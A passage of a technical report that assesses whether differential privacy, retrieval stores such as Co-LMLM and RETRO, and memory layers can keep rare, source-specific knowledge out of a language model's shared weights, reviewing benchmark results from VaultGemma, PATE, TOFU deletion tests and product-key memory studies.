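One source scores 2, which is detectable. Someone who guessed from the final weight whether the source had taken part would be right about 84% of the time. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, a score of 2 corresponds to ε ≈ 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget that was useless in the hospital example.

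With noise of 500 per step, the score falls to 0.2m. A feature held by one source scores 0.2, the guess is right only 54% of the time, and ε is about 0.7. A feature shared by twenty sources scores 4, so it is still clearly detectable. In this respect the filter does what OpenMined wants, because it suppresses what one source holds and passes what many hold.

The calculation is the same whether the feature is a fact or a way of reasoning. Of the hard cases in the earlier table, the news exclusive on a thousand sites scores 200 and passes, while the proof technique from one paper scores 0.2 and disappears. The grammar of a small language with only three sources scores 0.6 and might disappear too. A feature with five sources scores 1, so the shared part would retain a blurred version of it. More noise raises the number of sources a feature needs, but the transition stays gradual.

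Clipping makes it harder to learn from large sources, because each source's limited contribution is divided among all the features it contains. If a newspaper's contribution of size 1 is spread evenly over 100 unrelated features, each feature gets 1/√100 = 0.1. With noise of 500, a feature would need 200 such sources, rather than 20, to score 4. Real training is more complicated, since gradients change direction and shrink as the model learns, but the example shows why even fairly common facts can get lost.

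The noise also only discards information, and DP-SGD has no step that moves the blocked facts into a source store. Someone has to build that store in a separate step, using the source's data. The store can include the common material as well, since a second copy of English grammar in a publisher's store does no harm.

### The image-recognition evidence

OpenMined quotes two results on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the first, from Abadi and colleagues, an ordinary network reaches 98.3% accuracy and the same network trained privately reaches 90%. OpenMined doesn't give the privacy level for the 90%. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) reports that the method reaches 97% at ε = 8, so the 90% presumably comes from a much stricter privacy budget.

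The shapes of the ten digits are shared knowledge, which a perfect filter would keep, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the noise damages knowledge that should survive. Neither figure tests whether private training separates shared from source-specific knowledge. The drop also comes from hiding a single image, which is much easier than hiding everything from one source.

OpenMined's second result, using PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), looks better, at 98.5% with privacy and 99.2% without. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues designed PATE to divide the private data into separate portions and train one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on which digit a new image shows, and the procedure adds random noise to the vote counts and reveals only the winner. If 240 of 250 teachers vote for a 7, no single teacher can change the result. If the count is 126 to 124, one or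 two votes could decide it, and the noise hides whether they did.

Each answer from the teachers uses up some of the privacy budget, so they can give only a limited number. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues use these answers and unlabeled public images to train a "student" model, then deploy the student and keep the teachers private. On MNIST, the 250 teachers were individually right about 84% of the time, and their noisy vote was right 93% of the time. The student reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04 with only 100 labels from the teachers.

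The 98.5% comes from a later version by Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, which added a noisy check of whether enough teachers agree and left the question unanswered if they did not. When teachers agree, answering causes less privacy loss and the answer is more likely to be correct. The teachers answered 286 questions with a total privacy loss of ε = 1.97. On a harder task, with 150 printed symbols and 5,000 teachers, the student reached 75.5% at ε = 2.03, compared with 82.2% for a model trained without privacy.

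PATE is better suited to learning shared knowledge than OpenMined's brief description suggests. Its privacy proof allows for one changed example completely changing the teacher trained on it, so it in effect protects that teacher's whole portion of the data. If each portion came from one publisher, PATE would protect publishers, not just single records. The vote is also a fairly direct test of what sources have in common, because a fact that only one teacher has learned gets one vote out of 250. But these classification tasks had few possible answers, whereas a language model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at every position.

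OpenMined also claims that PATE "uniquely supports source attribution via individual teachers". This is true only while the teachers are answering. Once the student has learned from the winning votes, its answers come from a single set of weights, and deleting a teacher doesn't change them. An operator could keep the teachers running and record each one's votes, but every new question would then use up more of the privacy budget.

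This problem is not specific to PATE. Attributing an answer to a source means that the answer would change if the operator removed the source, and source-level differential privacy limits that change. The stronger the guarantee on the shared part, the less of its output anyone can attribute to a particular source. That is acceptable for knowledge like English grammar, but all useful attribution then has to come from the source stores.

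### Private language models

VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model in Google's Gemma family, is the largest test so far of private pretraining in an openly released language model. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, because a very large group makes the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients.

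The budget is strict, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can hold part of a long document or several short ones. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit. By the simple rule above, a publisher whose text fills 500 sequences has a budget of 1,000, which is too large to give meaningful protection. VaultGemma therefore filters out what is rare across sequences. A fact that a company repeats on every page of its own website is not rare in that sense, even if no other source mentions it.

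Sinha and colleagues compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, which had ordinary training, and with the older GPT-2. In the table, "guessing" is the score from choosing answers at random.

| Test | Guessing (%) | VaultGemma 1B (%) | Gemma 3 1B (%) | GPT-2 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
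| Social situations (SIQA) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, where it gets 28% of Gemma 3's score, as one would expect if private training mainly blocks rare facts. After allowing for guessing, it gets about 80% of Gemma 3's score on questions about social situations, but only about 40% on HellaSwag, which tests very common knowledge by asking a model to pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The comparison is rough because the two models belong to different generations, but it gives little support to the idea that the filter leaves general ability intact.

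To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact copies and near-copies that differed by up to 10%. They detected some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model but none in VaultGemma. So private training can stop a model from reproducing its training data, but it lowers the model's quality considerably. The test doesn't measure whether the model learned facts that one publisher had stated many times in different words.

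In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write whole Wikipedia-style articles, used another language model to split each article into separate claims, and compared the claims with the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many weights, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 XL, which was trained before these articles existed, scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma. In a related test, human raters agreed only moderately with the automatic scores, but they also found more unsupported claims from a privately trained model.

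In these articles, a privately trained model writes something false where a fact is missing. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads probability over more possible next tokens, some of them wrong. In a separable architecture, a source store may therefore have to override wrong answers from the shared part as well as supply missing ones.

They also measured how often a fact must recur before a model learns it under private training. They invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without privacy, once per pass was enough. At ε = 30 the model needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε ≤ 13 it learned nothing even at 60 per pass, or 900 over the whole run. (For the very loose privacy budget of ε = 1,311, the paper gives the threshold as both 7 and 30.) A GPT-2 that started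 from random weights did worse. These thresholds come from a small artificial training set and should not be applied to a model like VaultGemma, where each step averages over far more text. The results still show that repetition within a dataset can get a fact past a record-level filter, whether it comes from one source or sixty.

Some developers avoid most of the quality loss by pretraining normally and using private training only for fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues found that this leaves the knowledge from pretraining largely intact. But Sinha and colleagues point out that it protects only the fine-tuning data. It also does not separate the sources in the pretraining data.

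Some fine-tuning methods protect everything from one contributor. Chua and colleagues compared two of them. One uses the group rule above to convert a record-level guarantee into a guarantee for all of a user's records. The other changes DP-SGD so that it clips each user's combined contribution. This second method would suit a separable architecture, with publishers in place of users. No pretraining run on VaultGemma's scale appears to have used publishers as the protected unit.

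Such a run would be much noisier. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Suppose the same text came from 10 million sources, and the developer kept the same noise setting, number of steps and share of units per step. Each step would then include about 400 sources instead of 518,000 sequences, and the noise would be more than a thousand times larger relative to the greatest possible sum. Each source's gradient would be more reliable because it would average over more text, which would offset some of the added noise. Including more sources in each step would also help, but it would use up the privacy budget faster.

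### Feldman's long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to think that rare knowledge is too important to lose for the sake of a clean shared part. Real data tend to have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of case are very common and a great many are rare. For example, a collection of bird photographs may contain thousands of pictures of pigeons but only one of an unusual species.

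The learner cannot determine from that one photograph how rare the species is. Memorising its label gains nothing if the species never appears again, but improves accuracy on future photographs of it if they make up roughly one in every n, where n is the size of the training set. The learner has to memorise the label in both cases to benefit from the second. One such species hardly affects the error rate, but a long-tailed dataset contains so many that together they affect it a lot.

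Feldman defines how far a procedure A memorises the label yᵢ of an example xᵢ in a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct on xᵢ after training on S] − Pr[correct on xᵢ after training on S without example i]

Differential privacy limits this difference directly, since it bounds the first probability in terms of the second. His main result, in its simplest form, gives the cost:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-only examples that the model gets wrong)

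The factor τ₁ depends on how long the tail is. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds of case whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i). In this example, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind. A model that doesn't fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten possible labels.

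The argument assumes that the model can't work out the rare label from the other examples. That is reasonable for an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, but less so for the plural of a rare noun. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites later experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical setting applies to more typical datasets.

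A separable architecture could still memorise as much as Feldman's theorem requires, because the theorem applies to the whole system and leaves open where the memory is. The shared part could be differentially private, without memorising the rare bird, as long as a source store held the photograph and the system looked it up when needed. The whole system would no longer be differentially private, but that is intended, because the operator would protect the store by controlling who can use it.

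This reply seems right about facts, provided that the lookup works for similar cases as well as identical ones, because Feldman's gain comes from recognising the next photograph of the species, which will differ from the stored one. Skills are harder to replace with a lookup. A store can supply the paper containing the unusual proof technique, but the shared part must interpret the text and apply the technique without having been trained on it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features. This adds a further difficulty, because a system that kept each feature in a different store would have to combine them when answering a question.

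Nobody seems to have trained a language model that combines a shared part, private at the level of sources, with source stores that supply what the noise removed. *RAPID* (2025) comes close: it combines private training with retrieval, and it reports better quality than other private methods at the same privacy budget. But it generates images, and it puts public data in the external store and trains the weights on the private data, the reverse of what OpenMined proposes. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) moves rare knowledge of the kind Feldman describes into a separate memory bank, but it does this through the model's design instead of privacy noise.

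A partial test would be fairly easy to run, because VaultGemma's weights are public. Researchers could include the relevant documents in the prompt with each trivia question and measure how much of the gap between 11.2% and 39.8% closes. This would not establish that a publisher could withdraw, since VaultGemma protects individual sequences, not all of a publisher's text. But it would show whether a model trained under this much noise can still read and use a fact in its prompt.

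## Can a model learn to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Differential privacy keeps rare facts out of a model's weights by adding noise to everything the model learns. A group at Cornell University has tried a more selective method, which marks the facts in the training text and trains the model to fetch them from a store instead of predicting them. Small models trained this way answer many more factual questions than ordinary models of the same size, and an operator can delete a fact by deleting its entry. But the weights still hold some facts. With the store switched off, the model trained on the most data answers about half as many trivia questions as an ordinary model.

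### Retrieval as an extra

An early system, kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a store to an ordinary language model. It saves the model's internal vector at each position in a large text, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the saved vectors closest to the current one and mixes their tokens into the model's own prediction:

p(next token) = λ · p_store(next token) + (1 − λ) · p_model(next token)

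The number λ sets how much the store affects the prediction. kNN-LM searches the store at every token, even when the next word is "the", because it doesn't distinguish facts from ordinary language.

DeepMind's RETRO, presented in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), made retrieval part of training. It looks up chunks of text similar to the passage it is processing and processes them through extra attention blocks. Atlas, from Izacard and colleagues (2023), is also trained with retrieval, so that it can learn a new task from a few examples.

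OpenMined names RETRO as a candidate for the source stores. RETRO's best-known result is that a model with 7.5 billion weights performed about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The tests measured text prediction on the Pile, a benchmark made up of many text datasets, so they are little evidence of how well RETRO reasons. According to a survey, *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), RETRO beat Jurassic-1, a model of about GPT-3's size, on 10 of 16 datasets, and the larger Gopher on 9 of 16. RETRO has few weights, but the system as a whole is not small, because its database held up to two trillion tokens, roughly ten times as much text as models of that time usually trained on.

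Researchers disagree about how much RETRO gained from text that the tests shared with the database. The RETRO paper attributes "only a modest fraction" of the gains to leaked test passages. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) found that the gains came "almost exclusively" from copying tokens verbatim out of the retrieved text. Both could be true, because a shared name or phrase is enough for retrieval to help, even when the test document isn't a near-copy of anything in the database. A source store should copy facts, but this means that the match with GPT-3 is evidence about access to text, not about how well a small model can reason.

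RETRO also performs about as well as an ordinary baseline model when retrieval is switched off, which matters more for separation. Its developers see this as flexibility, but it also suggests that the weights learned about as much as they would have without a database. A publisher's text could therefore remain in the weights after the publisher withdrew it from the database.

This happens because the model still has to predict every token. When it gives probability p to the token that actually came next, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the model gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.05 from memory and 0.9 with a helpful passage. Retrieval then reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.1 but doesn't remove it, and the push returns to 0.95 whenever the search brings back the wrong passage. Most retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds retrieval only after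 training, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Leaving facts out of the loss

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) changed what the model has to predict for facts of the form (entity, relation) → value. The final version (2026) replaces "Large" in the title with "Limited", which better describes the aim of keeping as few facts as possible in the weights.

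GPT-4o marked facts of this form in a small set of documents. A smaller model learned from those examples and then annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which gave a database of 54.6 million entries. A sentence in the training text looks roughly like this:

Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

The part in braces is a database lookup. The model has to predict the query, "Napoleon, birth date", so it learns what to ask for. The loss skips the returned value:

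loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), where mₜ is 0 for the returned value and 1 elsewhere

The date then appears again in the sentence itself, where the model does have to predict it. Because the date is already in the context, the model can copy it. Once it has learned to do that, p is close to 1 and the push towards memorising is close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested the largest model they trained from scratch, which has 382 million weights, on FActScore. This test splits a generated biography into individual claims and measures the share that a reference source supports. The model scored 31.9%, against 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger. The comparison with Llama is somewhat unfair because Llama trained on much broader text, while their models trained only on Wikipedia. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge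 this for a related test. On five tests of general language understanding, their model averaged 37.8%, against 37.7% for the ordinary model. However, guessing gives 30.7%, so these tests could show only a small drop in score.

To test deletion, the researchers used TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned a model on all the authors, deleted the database entries for 5% of them, and compared it with a model that had never seen those authors. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two models on the deleted material (p > 0.05). Deleting the entries didn't reduce performance elsewhere, whereas NPO, a method that removes facts by further training, did.

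This comparison uses the right standard, a filtered model, but only for the fine-tuning stage. It is also close to the easiest possible case, because each invented author appears in only one dataset and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained everything TOFU teaches about these authors. Finding no difference also doesn't prove that there is none.

### How Co-LMLM works

Many facts don't fit the form (entity, relation) → value, and a model that must write its query as text may write one that matches nothing in the database. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removes both restrictions by letting a fact be any short stretch of text and using a vector as the query. (This is Yair Feldman of Cornell, not the Feldman of the long-tail argument.)

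The first step is again annotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the facts in 60,000 documents and wrote a question and a reworded answer for each fact. Two small models then learned to do the same work with less compute, one marking the facts and the other writing the questions and answers. For example, when a sentence gives a painter's birth date as "21 May 1925", the first model marks the date and the second writes the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" and the answer "May 21, 1925".

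The instructions to Gemini determine what counts as a fact, and therefore what goes into the store rather than the weights. Gemini was told to mark information that someone would plausibly search for, such as the date of the Battle of Gettysburg, but to leave "Paris is the capital of France" unmarked. This criterion is different from counting how many sources carry the information, and it gives different results in the hard cases from the start of the report. The news exclusive on a thousand sites passes through a differential-privacy filter, but here it goes into the store, with a separate entry for each site's copy. A proof technique from a single paper would mostly stay in the training text as ordinary prose, so the weights would be trained on it.

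During training, the model learns two things at once. It predicts the next token everywhere except inside the marked facts:

L_text = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), leaving out every position after an opening fact marker, up to and including the closing marker

The opening marker stays in the loss, because the model has to learn when to look something up. As before, the model restates the fact in the sentence after the lookup.

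The model also learns to search. At each opening marker, Co-LMLM takes the vector from the model's last layer, the hidden state, and uses it as the query f. It runs the matching question through the same model to get a second vector q. A contrastive loss then rewards the model for placing each fᵢ closer to its own question qᵢ than to the other questions in the batch:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ) ], with τ = 0.07

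Suppose a batch contains only two questions. If a query has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.7 to the other, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.81. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.99. Feldman and colleagues average this loss with the same loss in the other direction, which matches each question to its query, and add a quarter of the result to L_text.

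Feldman and colleagues use the questions only to train the search. If two documents report the same birth date in different words, their questions mean the same thing, so training moves their query vectors close together. The researchers run the trained model over the annotated text again to build the store. They save the hidden state at each opening marker as a key and the exact words of the fact as its value, with a link to the source document.

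When the model produces an opening marker, the system finds the closest key, inserts its value into the text, adds the closing marker, and lets the model continue. An operator can add a new collection without changing the weights by running the span marker and the model over it. This assumes that one operator is allowed to process everyone's text. Searching private stores held by several owners is harder.

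Co-LMLM's queries are vectors that people can't read, which makes it harder to see what the model was looking up. But a version that wrote its queries as text answered 7.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, while Co-LMLM answered 21.7%. The text version also took about 13 times as long to form each query. The values are readable in both versions.

### Results with the store on

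Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They also trained a 360-million-weight model on 90 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with Wikipedia mixed in near the end. The Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries. A larger store, which adds the web pages, has 2.2 billion.

They first measured perplexity on 1,000 Simple English Wikipedia articles, which were not in the training text but mostly repeat facts in the store. Among the models trained on Wikipedia alone, Co-LMLM reduced perplexity from 14.4 to 11.8 at the smaller size and from 14.0 to 10.5 at the larger. These figures leave out the model's uncertainty about when to start a lookup. Counting it in the least favourable way raised Co-LMLM's perplexity, but it was still the lower of the two.

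On unseen web pages, Co-LMLM with the store of 2.2 billion entries had lower perplexity than SmolLM2-360M, a model of the same size trained on over 40 times as many tokens. With only the Wikipedia store, it did poorly on the same pages, so the store's coverage matters a great deal. Phrases shared between the test pages and the store were the difficulty with RETRO, and Feldman and colleagues don't report how much of the web result here comes from such phrases.

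The table gives factual results for the models trained on web text, all with 360 million weights. Co-LMLM used the Wikipedia store. The last column shows the ordinary model with four retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt, which is standard RAG.

| Test | Ordinary model (%) | Co-LMLM (%) | Co-LMLM, store off (%) | Ordinary model with passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 42.5 |
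| Rare subjects (PopQA) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 | 33.9 |
| Difficult facts (SimpleQA) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 | 15.3 |
| Completing a statement (T-REx) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 86.4 |
| Supported claims in biographies (FActScore) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 | – |

Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's 21.7% on SimpleQA is level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. Both are older models, and the benchmark is meant to measure what a model can answer from memory, while Co-LMLM could search a store. The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which Co-LMLM scores higher on rare subjects and difficult facts and lower on trivia and statement completion. So accuracy alone doesn't justify choosing Co-LMLM over ordinary retrieval. Its main advantage for a separable architecture would be that its weights hold fewer facts.

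In most comparisons, Co-LMLM did about as well as the ordinary model on general language ability. On five multiple-choice tests, the web-trained Co-LMLM averaged 55.1%, against 55.0% for the ordinary model. Among the larger models trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM was slightly worse, at 40.6% against 41.8%. The tests cover everyday situations and easy school science. None requires a long chain of reasoning, so they can't show whether a model with fewer facts in its weights reasons as well as an ordinary one.

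Deletion on TOFU worked as it had for Zhao and colleagues. After the operator removed the entries for the chosen authors, the statistical test again found no difference between the model and one that had never seen them, and the model still performed well on other material.

No one has yet shown that a real publisher could withdraw in this way. The links to source documents would let an operator delete all of a publisher's entries at once. If fifty other sites report the same fact, the search would then return one of their entries and the answer would stay the same. That is the right outcome by the standard of a filtered model, but it complicates attribution. While the publisher's entry is present, the search may pick it as the closest match and the system may name the publisher as the source, even though the answer doesn't depend on it. A payment scheme based on retrieved entries would reward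 whichever of the fifty-one copies happened to have the closest key. (Models can also cite passages they did not use, and users can extract text from a store through their questions, which are separate kinds of failure.)

### What stays in the weights

The column with the store off is the most direct evidence about separation, but it needs careful reading. On trivia, Co-LMLM scores about half as high as the ordinary model. On SimpleQA, it answers 5 of 1,000 questions correctly and the ordinary model answers 13, so both score close to zero.

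On rare subjects it keeps nearly the whole score, 17.3% against 18.9%. Even SmolLM2-1.7B, which has almost five times as many weights and trained on 11 trillion tokens, reaches only 24.0%. Many of the right answers are therefore probably guesses, such as a plausible country or occupation, so the small drop doesn't mean that nothing was removed. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-weight model completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements without its database, against 52.0% for the ordinary model. One of the statements is "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ___", which a model could complete with the expected answer, "actor", without having heard of him.

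The biography scores are harder to explain. With its store off, 16.2% of Co-LMLM's claims were supported, compared with 11.9% of the ordinary model's. Co-LMLM may simply write safer sentences. FActScore measures the share of claims that are supported, so it is a poor guide to how many facts the weights contain.

Feldman and colleagues switch the store off by stopping the model from producing the fact marker, which is also a problem. The model has learned to state facts after a lookup, so it may do badly without one even when the fact is in its weights. A stricter test would first fine-tune the model to answer unrelated questions without lookups, and then ask about the facts that should be missing. One result from Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem. When they fine-tuned on TOFU, an ordinary model's loss on the answers fell quickly, while their model's loss on the returned values stayed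 high. This suggests that their model's weights were not learning those values.

Facts can still get into the weights in several ways, the simplest being that the annotators miss one. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the opening parts of 25 Wikipedia articles and looked over several of them by hand. The annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If the same rates held for the whole store, five or six million Wikipedia facts would have gone unmarked in training. The check didn't cover web pages, where the writing is less regular. In about 2% of the annotations, the question gave away its own answer or a fact from later in the document. Feldman and colleagues say such leaks put knowledge into the weights.

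The more often a fact is repeated, the more likely the annotators are to miss at least one mention. If a thousand documents state a fact and the annotators miss 2.6% of the mentions at random, about 26 mentions remain in the loss. That could be enough for the model to memorise the fact, since Ramesh and colleagues' GPT-2 needed only one mention per pass when it trained without privacy. The annotators are also supposed to leave later mentions of a fact in the same document unmarked. This probably does less harm, because the model can usually copy the fact from the earlier mention.

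The results fit this explanation, because the model keeps more of its score on trivia than on difficult facts, but familiar subjects are also easier to guess. This kind of leakage matters mainly for cases like the widely copied news exclusive, since most facts repeated that often have no owner.

A marked fact can also affect the weights as context, because the loss skips it but the model still uses it to predict the text that follows. Suppose a biography marks Lyon as a chemist's birthplace and says two sentences later that she missed the Rhône. In learning to predict "Rhône", the model may come to associate the chemist with that region, although it never had to predict the birthplace. This is a realistic concern, since Sindlinger and colleagues' models learned some facts without the sentences that stated them. Neither Cornell paper measures how much a model learns about marked facts this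 way.

Finally, the model may not use the store when it should. When it answers without a lookup, the answer comes from its weights, so it has no source to cite. When Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer, the web-trained model's SimpleQA score rose from 21.7% to 27.6%. On PopQA, forcing lookups corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

They also went through 100 of the PopQA answers, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of those, the model searched at the right point but got back entries without the answer. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, it found Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's. In 12 cases it never looked up what the question asked for, and in one it retrieved the right answer but didn't use it. A small model can therefore use retrieved facts reliably when it has been trained to do so,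 and most of the remaining errors come from the search.

### Storing skills as well as facts

Co-LMLM's annotators mark short facts, so methods and ways of reasoning go into the weights by design. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a store for procedures instead. A language model took worked solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems from a public collection and broke each one into smaller questions. For each question, it wrote a short general procedure that left out the particular calculations. This produced 32 million question-procedure pairs, with procedures averaging about 208 tokens. An entry might explain how to count the whole-number solutions of an equation whose variables have upper limits.

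The system, Reasoning Memory, starts the model's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The model completes it, and the system uses the model's next sentence as the search query. The system finds the closest stored questions and inserts their procedures into the reasoning as hints, with a separate set of attempts for each procedure. At the larger of two budgets, the model makes 30 attempts, three for each of ten procedures. Because long reasoning often indicates uncertainty, the system then drops procedures that tend to lead to it and keeps eight attempts, preferring shorter ones.

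Wu and colleagues tested three existing reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, without retraining them. At the larger budget, accuracy was on average 19.5% higher than without retrieval. Part of this gain came from making more attempts and selecting among them. The gain was 8.9% over a system that did the same without the procedures. In a pilot study, retrieving ordinary documents helped reasoning models little and sometimes made them worse, so the form of the stored material seems to matter.

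A store could therefore hold the proof technique from a single paper as a procedure, and excluding the paper would remove that procedure. But the models in this study had already trained extensively on mathematics and code, so a retrieved procedure may only have triggered a method they had already learned. The results don't show whether a model could apply a technique it hadn't been trained to use.

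## Can rare knowledge be kept in separate memory weights?

The stores described so far hold text, but a store can also be a large bank of trained weights, with the model using only a few entries for each input. Models with such a bank generally recall more facts than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation. In one design, blocking a sixteenth of the bank removed most of the model's knowledge of a subject. But these banks sort knowledge by topic or wording instead of by source, and the shared part of the model still learns facts.

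### Finding a few slots among a million

An ordinary feed-forward block compares its input with every key, so doubling the number of keys doubles the computation. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) greatly reduced the computation needed to search the keys by building each key from two halves.

Suppose there are two lists of 1,000 half-keys. Pairing every half-key in the first list with every one in the second gives 1,000,000 full keys, and each full key has its own slot, which holds a trained vector. The layer turns its input into a query, cuts the query into halves q₁ and q₂, and scores slot (i, j) as

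score(i, j) = q₁ · cᵢ + q₂ · c′ⱼ

where cᵢ and c′ⱼ are the two half-keys. Because the score is a sum, the layer can search the two lists separately. This takes 2,000 comparisons of half-length vectors, about as much work as 1,000 full comparisons, instead of a million. The layer then keeps the best k half-keys from each list and adds up the scores of the k × k pairs.

For example, with k = 2, the best half-keys might score 0.9 and 0.4 in the first list and 0.8 and 0.7 in the second. The four pairs then score 1.7, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1, so the layer reads the slots that score 1.7 and 1.6. No other slot can score higher than these, because replacing a lower-ranked half-key with either of the top two in its list would raise the pair's score. The output is a weighted average of the two slots' vectors, with weights of about 0.52 and 0.48.

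Lample and colleagues added 262,144 memory slots to a 12-layer model and trained it on 28 billion words of news. The model reached a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 16.0 for a 24-layer model without a memory, and ran about twice as fast.

Although training changes only the slots that an input reads, text from different sources probably updates many of the same slots. Each token in this model read 32 slots for each of four queries. If the reads were spread evenly, one pass over the text would update every slot about 14 million times. Slots also share half-keys. In the example with a million slots, each half-key belongs to 1,000 full keys, so a publisher's text that shifts one half-key changes how the model finds 1,000 slots.

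Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, propose a single table of knowledge entries, E, that every layer reads in its own way. For an input H, a layer computes

C = ReLU(H W_Q (E W_K)ᵀ / √d + b₁) · E W_V + b₂

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the other symbols are the layer's own weights, apart from the scaling constant d. If E is fixed, W_Q(E W_K)ᵀ/√d multiplies out to one table and E W_V to another, which leaves an ordinary feed-forward block. Guo and Chen take this as a formal basis for reading such blocks as memories. It also means that labelling E a knowledge base separates nothing by itself. When E is trained together with the rest of the model, they expect the same performance as from an ordinary transformer. They leave experiments and replaceable knowledge bases to future work.

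### How much a bigger memory helps

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) extended product-key memory to 128 billion weights in *Memory Layers at Scale*. They replaced up to three feed-forward blocks with memory layers that all read from the same pool of slots. Replacing six gave a higher loss than replacing three, which they take as a sign that a model needs both feed-forward and memory layers.

The table shows their results with a base model of 1.3 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. Natural Questions, like TriviaQA, tests factual recall. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, and random guessing on it would score 50%.

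| Model | Total weights (billions) | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | PIQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| With 1 million slots | 3.4 | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| With 64 million slots | 138.7 | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

The largest memory brought the small model close to Llama 2 7B on trivia, although training Llama took ten times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts model is a weak comparison because it did slightly worse on trivia than the ordinary model despite having almost three times as many weights.

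At a larger scale, Berges and colleagues added 64 billion memory weights to a base model of 8 billion. After training on a trillion tokens, the model with memory scored 68.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 63.6% for the base model, and 63.0% on MMLU, compared with 59.7%. It did better than the base model on one programming test (31.7% compared with 29.9%) and worse on another (42.2% compared with 44.2%).

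The extra weights therefore help most with facts, as one would expect if the model uses them to memorise. But Berges and colleagues don't report testing the model with the memory switched off, so we can't tell from their results how many facts the rest of the network holds.
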